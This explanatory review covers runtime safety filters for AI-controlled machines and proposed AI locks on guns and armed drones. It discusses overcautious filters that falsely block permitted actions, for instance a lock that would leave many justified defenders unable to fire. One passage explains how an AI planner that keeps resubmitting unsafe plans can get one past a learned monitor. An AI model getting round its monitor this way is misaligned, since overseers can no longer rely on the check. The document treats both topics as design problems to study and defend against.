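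A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 5 + 10 = 15 metres if braking begins after a 0.5-second delay, and in 15 + 10 = 25 metres if the delay is 1.5 seconds. The slower system has to start blocking one second earlier, when it is less clear whether the driver will brake unaided.

This produces more false blocks. Suppose attentive drivers begin braking at distances spread evenly between 12 and 32 metres from the wall, all of which leave room to stop. A system that must act at 15 metres would interrupt 15% of these drivers, while one that must act at 25 metres would interrupt 65%.

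The time between a monitor's checks also counts as delay. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on uncrewed aircraft by Slagel, White and colleagues, considers two drones flying towards each other, one of which must move sideways to avoid the other. Suppose each flies at up to 10 m/s, the required separation is 10 metres and the sideways acceleration is 5 m/s². The paper's formula then requires the drone to start its manoeuvre 60 metres away if the monitor checks every half second, and 80 metres away if it checks every 1.5 seconds.

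The delay is much longer when a robot consults a language model. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, Iqbal (2026) simulated a robot that used a small language model to interpret corridor signs and delivery requests. On the robot's onboard computer, the model could take most of a minute to answer, while people kept walking around the robot. When the model answered immediately, the robot entered a closed corridor about one time in four, compared with one in a hundred when the model reasoned fully.

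While the model reasons, the robot follows its old plan, and Iqbal's monitor calculates the latest moment at which the robot can abandon that plan and brake without coming too close to anyone. A clock triggers the brakes at that moment unless a new plan has passed the same check. This reduced late arrivals by up to 64% compared with a robot that stood still while the model reasoned. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) also converts limits on a machine's state into time limits. Engineers do the conversion in advance, so the scheduling software needs no model of the machine at run time.

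### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a car is a proof about equations that describe the car. If the equations assume 5 m/s² of braking but a wet road allows only 2.5, a car travelling at 10 m/s that starts braking 10 metres from a wall will hit it at about 7 m/s. Engineers can redo the proof for the worst road they expect, but then the car will start braking at 20 metres on dry roads too. A more cautious model leads to fewer missed harms but more false blocks.

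The filter also needs accurate and recent sensor readings. Gao and colleagues warn that slow perception can invalidate a physical safety guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a filter can fail at the same time as the planner if both use the same corrupted camera feed or map. For example, if the camera misses a wall, both the AI driver and the filter will treat the road as clear, so the filter won't stop the car.

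Forward invariance applies only to a machine that starts in the safe set. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of a car that needs 10 metres to stop, the filter can slow the car before impact but can't prevent the collision. The proof is still correct because it doesn't cover this situation.

There must also be a working fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane can't, and a surgical robot that freezes halfway through a cut may injure the patient. In crowds, uncertainty about where people will go can rule out every plan. *CoCoNav* (2026) describes a navigation system for crowds that checks a normal plan and a contingency plan. If neither passes, the system brakes as a last resort, though nothing has shown that braking is safe in that situation.

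Finally, someone must be able to write the hazard as a formula. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) calls this an important limitation of safety filters, because they can only evaluate actions, states and constraints expressed in a suitable form. Distance to a wall is easy to express, but nobody has a function *h* that is positive when a shot is justified and negative when it is not.

A safety formula can omit even a physical hazard. In Iqbal's simulations, the robot never collided with anyone while it was moving. But its safety check ignored moments when it was at rest, and in 23% of the main simulated missions a pedestrian walked into the stopped robot. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, so real people would probably do this less often. Whether such a collision counts as harm depends on the robot's weight and where it stops, but the formula excluded these collisions regardless.

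AI planners add a further difficulty because they can try again after a rejection. If a learned monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe plan, independently each time, a planner that submits 100 unsafe plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) extends the usual guarantee to systems that retry and select among their outputs. It notes that barrier-function filters already withstand such selection if they have full state information and a correct model. These filters define the whole set of permitted commands, so retrying doesn't help a planner get an unsafe command through.

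### Why a safety proof allows false blocks

The safety theorem requires forward invariance, which means that the car stays in some safe set, even if that set is needlessly small. A filter that never lets the car move therefore satisfies the theorem, and so does one that brakes 100 metres from every wall.

The usual proof also considers anything that could happen, however unlikely, whereas the decision to block depends on how likely harm is. A filter that must exclude every possible collision has to assume that a pedestrian might turn and run into the road. Over half a second, this assumption restricts the robot only slightly. But a robot may wait half a minute for a language model, and in that time a person walking at 1.5 m/s could reach any point within 45 metres, so the robot could hardly move.

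Iqbal therefore replaced worst-case limits with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a margin around a forecast. The method compares predicted and actual pedestrian paths in a set of simulated scenes and records the worst error in each. It then makes the margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of those errors. In a new scene from the same source, pedestrians will stay within the margin with at least that probability. This lets the robot keep moving, but the guarantee allows occasional failures and no longer holds if people in a real corridor walk differently from the simulated ones.

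Limiting false blocks requires a separate theorem. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) prove what they believe is the first such theorem for a sampling-based filter. Before passing a command, their filter simulates many randomly sampled sequences of later commands. If it finds a safe one, it passes the command and stores that sequence as a backup. It intervenes only if none of them is safe.

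The guarantee against false blocks works because repeated sampling is unlikely to miss a common option. If more than 1% of the sequences that the sampler might generate were safe, 300 independent samples would all be unsafe less than 5% of the time. An intervention is therefore good evidence that safe options were scarce among the sequences that the sampler tends to produce. But there may be a safe, skilful manoeuvre that it almost never generates, and an expert driver about to perform it would be falsely blocked.

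Park and colleagues prove separately that the stored backup always leads somewhere safe if the samples end with the vehicle at rest and the simulation extends far enough ahead to include the whole stop. The theorem would hold even if the sampler were poor and the filter intervened constantly.

### Filters that interfere less

Giving a filter more ways to recover enlarges the safe set, which leaves the main controller more freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does this with a version of Simplex that has several backup controllers. Engineers analyse each controller in advance, and the filter uses the results to calculate the permitted region for current conditions. In a preliminary test, this calculation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a control cycle of 50 milliseconds.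 A guarantee has to allow for the worst case, but even then a car at 10 m/s would travel only about 4 centimetres during the calculation.

Another approach takes control from the pilot gradually instead of all at once. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, using a weight between 0 and 1. Far from any limit, the weight is 0 and the pilot has full control. The weight rises as the aircraft nears a limit, and at 1 the backup has full control. The method avoids some of the heavy calculation in other barrier-function filters, which makes it practical for an aircraft.

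The filter was tested with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on a modified F-16 fighter, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. It enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position. Pilots deliberately tried to break those limits with some of their commands, but the aircraft stayed within them every time. A human was flying, so the flights did not test the filter with an AI pilot, although the method allows for one.

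*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) focuses on the recovery manoeuvre for robots working at the limits of their performance. Its method bases the timing of the switch to recovery on how well the robot can recover, how much better recovery would be than carrying on, and how abrupt the handover would be. This is closer to how a human supervisor would decide than a rule that intervenes whenever the robot reaches a boundary.

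The filter can also be learned, which helps with machines too complicated for an exact safe set, but its estimates will sometimes be wrong. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a method that tracks these errors during operation and adjusts the threshold at which the learned filter takes over. It aims to switch at the right time to the safest policy available, which may still be imperfect.

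### Proofs that a computer checks

People make mistakes in long proofs, so some engineers write them in a form that a computer can check line by line. Slagel and colleagues wrote such a proof for Simplex. They treated the main controller as a black box, so it could be a neural network or any other program, as long as the motion it produces stays within stated bounds.

With their general theorem, engineers need to prove only three things about a particular aircraft. First, it must start in a suitable safe state. Second, while the main controller flies, the aircraft must stay safe between checks, and any handover must happen in a state the backup can handle. Third, from that state, the backup must keep the aircraft safe for as long as the backup is in control. In one example, where one drone follows another, they discovered the need for a maximum interval between checks only while writing the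 proof. Ordinary tests with frequent checks might never have revealed it.

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) proves properties of a monitor's code. The monitor is for robots that work beside people and contains no learned component. It reads the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal, then assigns one of four risk levels. The level determines whether the robot continues, slows down, makes a protective stop or makes an emergency stop. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a language for both programs and proofs, so the computer-checked proofs apply directly to the code that runs.

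One theorem shows that the robot continues unrestricted only if the monitor classifies the situation as safe. Another shows that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its policy allows. This second proof covers only the step from risk level to response, not the sensors or the choice of thresholds, so it does not rule out false blocks. If an engineer sets the warning distance at five metres where one would do, the robot will slow down needlessly even though the theorem still holds. Rashid ran the monitor on seven invented situations and has not yet connected it to a physical robot.

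### How many trials make a case

Testing can cover the sensors, the machinery and the thresholds together. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

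After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To support a claim that a brake misses no more than one dangerous situation in 1,000, engineers need to test it in about 3,000 dangerous situations without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4,700 tests in total.

Small test programmes leave the failure rate highly uncertain. Fourteen successes in fourteen trials, as in the F-16 flights, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 19%. Even that figure assumes the scenarios were a random sample of future flights, which they weren't. The case for that filter therefore depends heavily on the proof, and the flights serve as a check that the aircraft behaves roughly as modelled.

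Testing alone can't practically show that a failure is extremely rare. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" event, which is one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and any important change to the software could mean starting again.

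Engineers can reach low failure rates sooner by combining layers. If the main controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the filter misses one error in 1,000, the combination fails once in a million hours, provided that the two failures are independent. But if 1% of the controller's errors come from a camera fault that also blinds the filter, the combined rate rises to about 11 failures per million hours, 10 of them caused by the shared fault.

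Tests for false blocks use harmless actions, which are much easier to collect than dangerous ones. Showing that a gun lock's false-block rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless uses without a false block. Range shooting could supply that many, but it would reveal little about shots in self-defence, which matter most. Those are rare, and a learned monitor may respond differently to a staged attack than to a real one.

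Simulations make it easy to run many trials. Iqbal ran 1,500 simulated missions for each way of deciding how long the language model should reason. The target for close calls was at most 3%, or about 45 in 1,500 missions, and no version had more than two. Because the study compared several versions against three targets, a bad version may pass by luck. Iqbal therefore required much stronger evidence from each test than the usual 5% significance level demands, which kept the chance of approving any bad version among the seven planned versions below 5%.

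The bound applies only to the conditions the trials sampled. Live runs on the robot's computer were compared with less resource-intensive offline replays in 300 pairs of simulated missions per task. The two methods agreed on all three kinds of failure in 24 of the 32 missions where either recorded a failure. This supports using replays, but both methods used simulated pedestrians, so running more simulated missions would reduce the statistical uncertainty without showing how real people behave.

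### What the aviation standard asks for

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, sets out how to build these filters for aircraft. The 2021 version is mainly for uncrewed aircraft with unassured functions, meaning functions not developed to the usual aviation standards, including machine learning. One worked example covers an AI autopilot, and another, on avoiding collisions with the ground, treats the human pilot as the unassured function.

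The standard requires a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. Designers must develop these components as rigorously as a separate safety assessment requires. They must also measure the effects of delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and make sure the recovery function is ready when the monitor selects it.

Designers must also work out where the system provides protection. It does so only where the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. If a monitor works down to a height of 30 metres but the recovery manoeuvre needs at least 50, the system provides no protection below 50 metres, and they must ensure that nobody relies on it there.

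The standard requires designers to set a threshold that keeps the aircraft within its safe limits, but only recommends that they choose one with an acceptable rate of false alarms. An aircraft could therefore meet every requirement and still interrupt its pilot far too often.

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) compared the standard with their own preliminary recommendations for NASA, which are stricter about the main controller. The standard allows a filter to replace conventional assurance of a complex function, though it warns against using one to excuse poor design. Brat and Pai argue that developers should still check the function as fully as they would without a filter, because the filter and the function may interact dangerously. They also want the monitor to keep working under conditions that disable the system it monitors, which would rule out relying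 on a single shared camera.

They are more permissive about false alarms, suggesting that a higher rate may be tolerable where safety is more critical. That makes sense for a drone that can climb away and resume its route, but not for a gun lock.

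## Simulations and proposals for guns that refuse to fire

A few guns on sale check who is holding them before they fire, but guns that would judge why the holder is shooting exist only as simulations and proposals. Most of the evidence about them therefore concerns whether a machine can reason correctly from the right facts, with very little on whether it could get those facts.

### Guns that recognise their owner

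A personalised handgun, or smart gun, stays locked until it recognises an authorised user. The Trace (2023) reported that the American company Biofire opened pre-orders in April 2023 for a 9mm pistol with a fingerprint reader and facial recognition, which nearly always uses machine learning. The design is meant to reduce suicides, accidental shootings by children, and crimes committed with stolen guns. It could prevent a teenager's suicide with a parent's gun, but not the suicide of the parent, who is an authorised user.

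Maryland State Police (2026) counted three personalised handguns on sale in June 2026. Maryland had approved only the Biofire, in December 2024. The state's Handgun Roster Board based this review on public documents and commissioned no independent analysis.

Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 2C:58-2.9* (2023), the state can approve a personalised handgun only on the basis of tests by an independent accredited laboratory. Dealers must then stock at least one approved model. A state commission set the performance standards in July 2023, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*. But Biofire's chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, had told The Trace that he did not plan to submit his gun. Submitting it might have forced every gun shop in the state to stock such weapons. The stocking requirement seems to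 have discouraged the tests that would have shown whether the guns work.

Independent figures for how often these guns fail to unlock for their owners are therefore scarce. The rate depends partly on how a gun combines its checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the face check and the fingerprint check each fail to recognise the owner 2% of the time, independently. If either match unlocks the gun, the owner is locked out once in 2,500 attempts. If the gun needs both, the owner is locked out about once in 25. Accepting either match also gives a thief two chances of a false match. The failures may not be independent, because a struggle in the dark could spoil both checks at once.

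### Sights that time the shot

Some guns already delay a shot to improve accuracy. Zaid Al-Ali's article in Verfassungsblog describes precision-guided firearms, which combine digital optics, ballistic calculation and target tracking. In some designs, the shooter marks a target and holds the trigger, and the gun fires only when the barrel is lined up. This blocks shots that would miss in real time, but it doesn't check whether shooting the target is lawful, so it also helps someone committing murder.

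Al-Ali argues that the same technology could stop a gun from firing at forbidden targets. The sights show that a computer can intervene between the trigger pull and the shot. But following a target a person has chosen is easier than classifying everyone who might walk into view, so a sight's accuracy is weak evidence of how often such a lock would be wrong.

### Proving that a shot is wrong

Bringsjord and colleagues tried to automate the moral judgement itself. Their lock relies on the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in the ethics of self-defence and war that permits some acts with both good and bad effects. In their version, an action is permissible if:

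1. it is not forbidden in itself;
2. its net benefit exceeds a set positive amount, γ;
3. the person intends the good effects, and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not the means of achieving the good ones; and
5. the person would rather not have been in a situation that required the action.

The simulated lock does not check the fifth condition, which concerns what someone would have preferred in other circumstances. This is hard to express in logic and slow to compute, so the researchers left it for later work.

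The fourth condition is hard to reconcile with self-defence. If an officer saves bystanders by killing a gunman, the death looks like the means of saving them. The usual answer is that the officer intends to stop the gunman, and the gunman's death is a side effect. A lock based on this answer would have to distinguish an officer who shoots to stop from one who shoots to kill, though both may aim at the chest. The third condition raises a similar problem. A woman who shoots her violent ex-husband to save her life, but also wants him dead, would fail it even if her shot was lawful.

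The researchers wrote their rules in a formal logic with symbols for what people know, believe, want, intend and ought to do. A program called ShadowProver then searched for proofs. In the first simulation, a man tries to shoot innocent people. The rule against killing starts from the idea that death cuts off every goal the victim still has. In the formulas, one person prevents another from reaching a goal if he

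- knows that the other person wants the goal and means to achieve it;
- knows that the other person plans an action that will succeed unless he interferes;
- knows that his own action will block the goal; and
- carries out that action.

Preventing people from achieving their goals in this way is forbidden unless double effect provides an exception. ShadowProver proves that the man must not fire and finds no exception, so the gun locks. The definition fits this case a little loosely, because a man firing into a crowd knows almost nothing about his victims' plans, though he presumably knows that they plan to go on living.

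In the second simulation, a shot kills the attacker and saves four law enforcement officers. ShadowProver proves that the doctrine of double effect permits the shot, so the gun stays unlocked. On an ordinary Apple laptop, without hand-tuned optimisation, the program took less than a second to prove that the attacker's gun must lock and three seconds to prove that the police gun must stay unlocked.

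The researchers supplied the facts as formulas, including each person's intentions, and used no camera or microphone. The proof times therefore exclude the time needed to work out what is happening. The simulations show that the logic gives the intended answer in two simple cases when someone has already identified the murderer. They provide no error rate for real scenes.

### Two seconds with a locked gun

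Suppose a man with a knife will reach a woman in two seconds, and her gun has this kind of lock, which stays shut until the AI proves that an exception applies. If the proof took three seconds, as it did for the police shot, the gun would unlock one second after he reached her, even if the AI perceived everything instantly and correctly.

A computer ten times faster would finish the proof in 0.3 seconds, leaving 1.7 seconds for the AI to perceive the scene and for the defender to aim and fire. But in a logic this expressive, no program can always determine that a proof does not exist, so designers would have to set a time limit after which the search counts as a failure. The gun would then stay locked for a murderer, as it should, but also for a defender whose proof needed another half second.

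She also needs the AI to establish every condition. The researchers split the third condition in two, which made five clauses. If the AI could establish each clause for 90% of justified defenders, and its failures were independent, it would establish all five for only 59%, and the other 41% would have a locked gun. These percentages are invented, but errors compound in this way in any test that requires several things to be true at once.

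If the gun started unlocked instead, the attacker in the first simulation could have most of a second to shoot before the AI finished its proof.

The lock has much more time if it can start work before anyone aims. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine replaying the 2019 shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. Their AI has registered the rifle in the car and the few places where its owner may use it, so the rifle will not fire in the car park. This is the best case for the idea, because the AI has minutes instead of seconds. A householder facing a burglar would not have that much notice. The police would also face the delay, because an AI guards their guns too in the imagined replay.

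### A governor for armed drones

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, led the design of an "ethical governor" for weapons that choose their own targets. It is a filter between the controller that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The governor handles each proposed attack as follows:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as that the target is close to a hospital.
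2. It checks these against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them.
3. It checks that the rules of engagement positively require the attack, and blocks it if they don't.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that should harm the fewest civilians, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the target's military importance.

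After a block, the drone resumes its mission and the operator receives the reason. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) called the governor the most advanced prototype of a machine that reasons about everything it is ethically permitted to do.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The designers invented the figures for each weapon's effects and for tolerable civilian harm. They also assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately, so these tests share the main weakness of the gun simulations.

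The governor, like the gun lock, holds fire unless it finds grounds to permit an attack. This default does less harm on a drone, which has no pilot to defend. Soldiers who were counting on the strike may still die, but the governor does not disarm a person under attack, as a gun lock can.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a project funded by DARPA, the American military research agency, that may provide more demanding tests. The researchers plan to simulate many variants of each mission, including the convoy scenario, and to score how a weapon behaves relative to the mission's difficulty and the weapon's design. On one of their scales, 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it just meets the legal minimum. They have not yet reported any results.

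### A short list of forbidden targets

Galliott and Scholz think a weapon should attempt much less. Humans would still choose the target, but the weapon would abort if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol such as the Red Cross, a protected site, or someone surrendering. They call this "minimally just AI". Their main argument is that a machine reasoning about everything permissible has to resolve conflicts between interests, which gives it more ways to make a fatal error. A short, fixed list needs less interpretation.

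The design is aimed at mistakes and surprises, so the weapon holds fire only when a protective symbol appears unexpectedly. If commanders have already seen a red cross on a building and concluded that the enemy is misusing it, the weapon attacks as ordered. This leaves the difficult judgement to humans, but the weapon will not stop a war crime planned by someone who knew the symbol was there.

Minimally just AI was only a concept in 2018, but it influenced a product called Athena AI. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes this Australian system, which uses trained image models to find non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers wrote a 70-page framework for it, which they review every six months. The system alerts the operator but does not block the weapon.

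Athena's co-founder Stephen Bornstein said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that Australian government scientists had assessed the system in a targeting exercise where civilians and protected people changed roles during the exercise. He said Athena made decisions faster and more lawful, but gave no figures. He also said that it makes it possible to call off a strike if a civilian enters the danger area, and that humans still have to authorise the attack.

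Other researchers found no benefit from labels of this kind. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 54 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short clips in which a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Each clip had a correct label imitating Athena's, an incorrect one or none. The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred them and tested another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

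With only 27 people in the second round, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason to distinguish alerts from locks. Trainees who ignored the labels were unaffected by them, whether the labels were right or wrong. A lock would act on its own classification whatever the gunner thought, so it could prevent more mistakes than a label, but all of its own mistakes would take effect too.

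Al-Ali proposes "limited-target firearms", which would apply the short-list approach to civilian and military guns, but he cites no prototype. He suggests in Verfassungsblog that governments start with research funding, purchasing preferences and supervised trials, and make the technology compulsory only if it proves effective. That order makes sense because nobody yet knows the error rate.

The designs follow different strategies and have reached different stages:

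| Design | Strategy | What exists | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised handgun | Permission in advance | Products on sale | Usually, if it recognises faces |
| Fire-control sight | None: it improves aim | Products in use | Possibly, for tracking |
| Lock by Bringsjord and colleagues | Judging the justification on the spot | Two simulations | None |
| Ethical governor | Judging the justification on the spot | Prototype tested on simulated drones | None in the rules; target recognition assumed |
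| Minimally just AI | Blocking only what nothing could justify | Concept, and a related product that alerts | Yes, to recognise people and symbols |
| Limited-target firearm | Blocking only what nothing could justify | Proposal | Yes, to classify targets |

### False locks

Gun owners fear that a lock will fail when they need the gun. How much this matters depends on how often they will need it. Let *d* be the yearly chance that the owner needs the gun to save a life, *f* the chance that the lock then wrongly holds, and *u* the yearly chance of a killing that the lock would prevent. If each event costs one life, the lock saves lives on balance when

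*u* > *f* × *d*.

A personalised gun that locks its owner out one time in 100 saves lives overall if a fatal misuse by someone else is more than a hundredth as likely as a life-saving defence. That condition seems easy to meet in a home with children, though a quick-opening safe might meet it too. A lock that judges purpose would prevent more kinds of killing, including murders by the owner. But if it fails 41% of justified defenders, as in the example above, the killings it prevents must be more than 41% as likely as life-saving defences for it to save lives overall.

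The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm also objects to the official standards. NRA-ILA (2023) complained that one of New Jersey's rules, that a handgun must not deform or deteriorate through firing, seemed to leave no room for ordinary wear. It also doubted that any manufacturer would apply, and Biofire, at least, did not apply in 2023.

Police officers are more likely than householders to need their guns, so *d* is larger for them, and an officer may have to use a wounded colleague's weapon. But *u* is larger too, because suspects sometimes grab officers' guns. Galliott and Scholz suggest that AI in weapons might prevent killings such as one committed with a handgun stolen from a police officer. Registering a whole unit as authorised users would let officers fire each other's guns, but it would not remove the delay if a lock needs three seconds to approve a shot.

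### Unlocked guns and tampering

An attacker can choose a gun without a lock, and the United States already has hundreds of millions of them. Al-Ali replies in Verfassungsblog that many offences are impulsive. In his example, a panicking soldier about to shoot a child finds the trigger locked, and is unlikely to draw a second weapon and kill the child deliberately. The argument is persuasive for panic and accidents but much weaker for school shootings, which open his article, because people who plan an attack for weeks have time to find another gun.

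Bringsjord and colleagues answer the same objection by proposing sensors across a city. The killers in the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* used smuggled rifles, which would not have had a manufacturer's lock, but an AI outside the guns might have detected the men on their way.

Owners or thieves may also try to remove a lock. Bringsjord's team would build the ethical rules into hardware that nobody can alter, though they concede that the problem needs much more discussion. New Jersey's standards likewise require the personalised technology to be a permanent part of the handgun. If a permanent lock contains a trained model, the manufacturer can't easily correct it when it misjudges a certain kind of scene. Allowing updates would make the lock easier to repair, but also easier to tamper with.

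In war, the enemy may try to fool the lock by falsely displaying protected symbols. Galliott and Scholz point out that this is already a war crime in many circumstances and that the Red Cross could help identify false sites. They also cite conflicting experiments on whether altered road signs can fool image recognition. One team fooled a classifier every time, while another found that a different kind of model made no mistakes on the same signs. Their conclusion that more research is needed is reasonable because neither experiment involved a weapon.

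### Moral deskilling and reliance on the lock

People who leave moral decisions to a machine may lose the ability to make them, which ethicists call moral deskilling. Al-Ali answers that targeting civilians is unambiguously wrong, so a lock that blocks it takes away no judgement worth practising. That answer works for a lock that acts very rarely. The objection is stronger against a rifle that used the ethical governor's approach, because a soldier whose gun approved or blocked every shot would get much less practice.

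The more immediate danger is that people stop checking. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe omission errors, in which a user fails to act because an automated system gave no warning. A soldier who expects the gun to lock when aimed at a child may take an unlocked trigger as a sign that the target is an adult. Some of the harmful shots that the lock fails to block would then be ones the soldier would never have fired with an ordinary gun. Their trainees showed no sign of such reliance, but a session of about 20 minutes is too short to reveal habits that take years to form.

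### Who controls the list

Al-Ali acknowledges that many Americans see limits on guns as a step towards control of the population. He replies that cars and medical equipment already restrict what people can do. That supports a rule to stop guns from firing at civilians, but it doesn't address who could change the rule later. A government able to update every lock could stop guns from firing at its police while exempting police guns from the same limits, or it could disable its opponents' guns altogether.

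Bringsjord's team prefer ethical rules to legal ones partly because some countries' laws differ greatly from standard Western ethics. Ethical rules would protect people from a lock that enforced an unjust law. But someone still has to choose the ethical theory and the value of γ, and the people most affected may have no say in either. Fixed hardware and a short public list would limit what a government could do secretly, but also which mistakes it could correct.

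### Humanitarian law and international rules

Humanitarian lawyers doubt that machines can tell combatants from civilians, or from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to rule out autonomous weapons that target people, because these distinctions depend on context, conduct and intent. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* responds that such critics treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The same objection applies to simple claims that weapon locks are reliable, since the same image model may do well in daylight and badly in smoke.

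The lawyers' objection is weaker against a lock that can only stop an attack a human has ordered. An autonomous weapon that fails to recognise a surrender may kill someone no human chose to kill, but if such a lock makes the same mistake, the outcome is usually the same as with no lock, unless soldiers had come to rely on it.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not yet adopted a treaty on them. In May 2025 Austria's ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter said legally binding rules were urgently needed by 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

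A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover gun locks, because they don't select targets. The treaty could matter more for a system like the ethical governor, which is part of a weapon that selects targets. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined the Protocol to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Galliott and Scholz argue that adding minimally just AI to an existing weapon would require a new review, and that the ability to avoid protected targets might become a recommended standard in such reviews. Article 36 applies to weapons of war, so locks on privately owned pistols are left to national law.

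## Experiments on judging threat and intent in seconds

The gun locks simulated so far relied on facts that their designers typed in. To work outside those simulations, a lock would have to detect an object, such as a gun in someone's hand, recognise an act, such as an attack, and judge whether the act was justified, all within seconds. Psychologists have spent more than twenty years testing how well people detect guns, and engineers now test how well AI detects guns and fights. Neither group seems to have tested how well people or AI can judge within seconds whether an act is justified. The AI systems below all contain learned components, but they only send alerts or describe video and do not block actions.

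### How people decide whether to shoot

The usual laboratory test is the first-person shooter task. Participants look at a series of neighbourhood scenes until a man appears holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. They must press "Shoot" or "Don't Shoot" before a deadline.

The deadline affects how racial bias appears. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, when people have 630 milliseconds, bias appears more reliably in their mistakes, and they shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men. When they have 850 milliseconds, bias tends to appear in their response times instead, and they are quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men and slower to hold fire on unarmed Black men than on unarmed White men. The longer deadline puts little pressure on people. In an experiment reanalysed in *Modeling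 truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, they missed it in only 3% of trials.

Both papers use a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, "shoot" or "don't shoot". For someone who starts midway between them, the chance of a mistake is

1 / (1 + e^(*va*/*s*²)),

where *v* is the average speed at which evidence builds up, *a* is the distance between the boundaries and *s* is the amount of noise. People in a hurry settle for less evidence, which makes *a* smaller. If *va*/*s*² is 3, to take an invented value, they are wrong about 5% of the time. Halving *a* cuts their average thinking time by about two thirds but raises the error rate to 18%.

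Studies disagree about which mistakes racial bias affects. *Pulling away from the trigger*, a large study, found no racial difference in decisions about unarmed men, but its participants failed to shoot armed White men more often than armed Black men. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, more than 400 police officers and civilians made fewer errors and responded faster with armed Arab targets than with armed White ones. These differences were small, at 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations. Mekawi and Bresin's 2015 meta-analysis of 42 studies found even smaller average differences between Black and White targets.

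Police experiments can be more realistic. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reviews 15 eye-tracking studies. In nine of them, officers had to shoot or hold fire in video simulations, virtual reality or live-fire exercises. Officers who decided correctly tended to look at the right place. In a study by Vickers and Lewinski, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18% to 71%. About 18% of elite officers and 62% of rookies fired at a man who had drawn a phone. The study involved only 24 officers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap suggests that training or experience matters a great deal.

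The standard task counts shooting anyone with a gun as correct, even if that person would be a plain-clothes officer or a homeowner defending herself. It therefore measures how well people identify objects under pressure, and a machine could do better than people at it without being able to judge whether an armed person's actions were justified.

### Cameras that look for guns

Gun detectors perform well in their developers' own tests. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 images it had not seen before, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. But four in five of those images contained a weapon, while almost none from a school corridor would, so a much larger share of detections there would be false. The system also waits for consistent results across several frames, which reduces false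 alarms but delays its response.

There is less independent evidence. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) reported that four of the state's 24 school systems used AI to look for weapons on camera. It concluded that no weapon detection system was completely accurate and that a person had to check every alert. A camera also can't detect a gun in a bag or under a coat.

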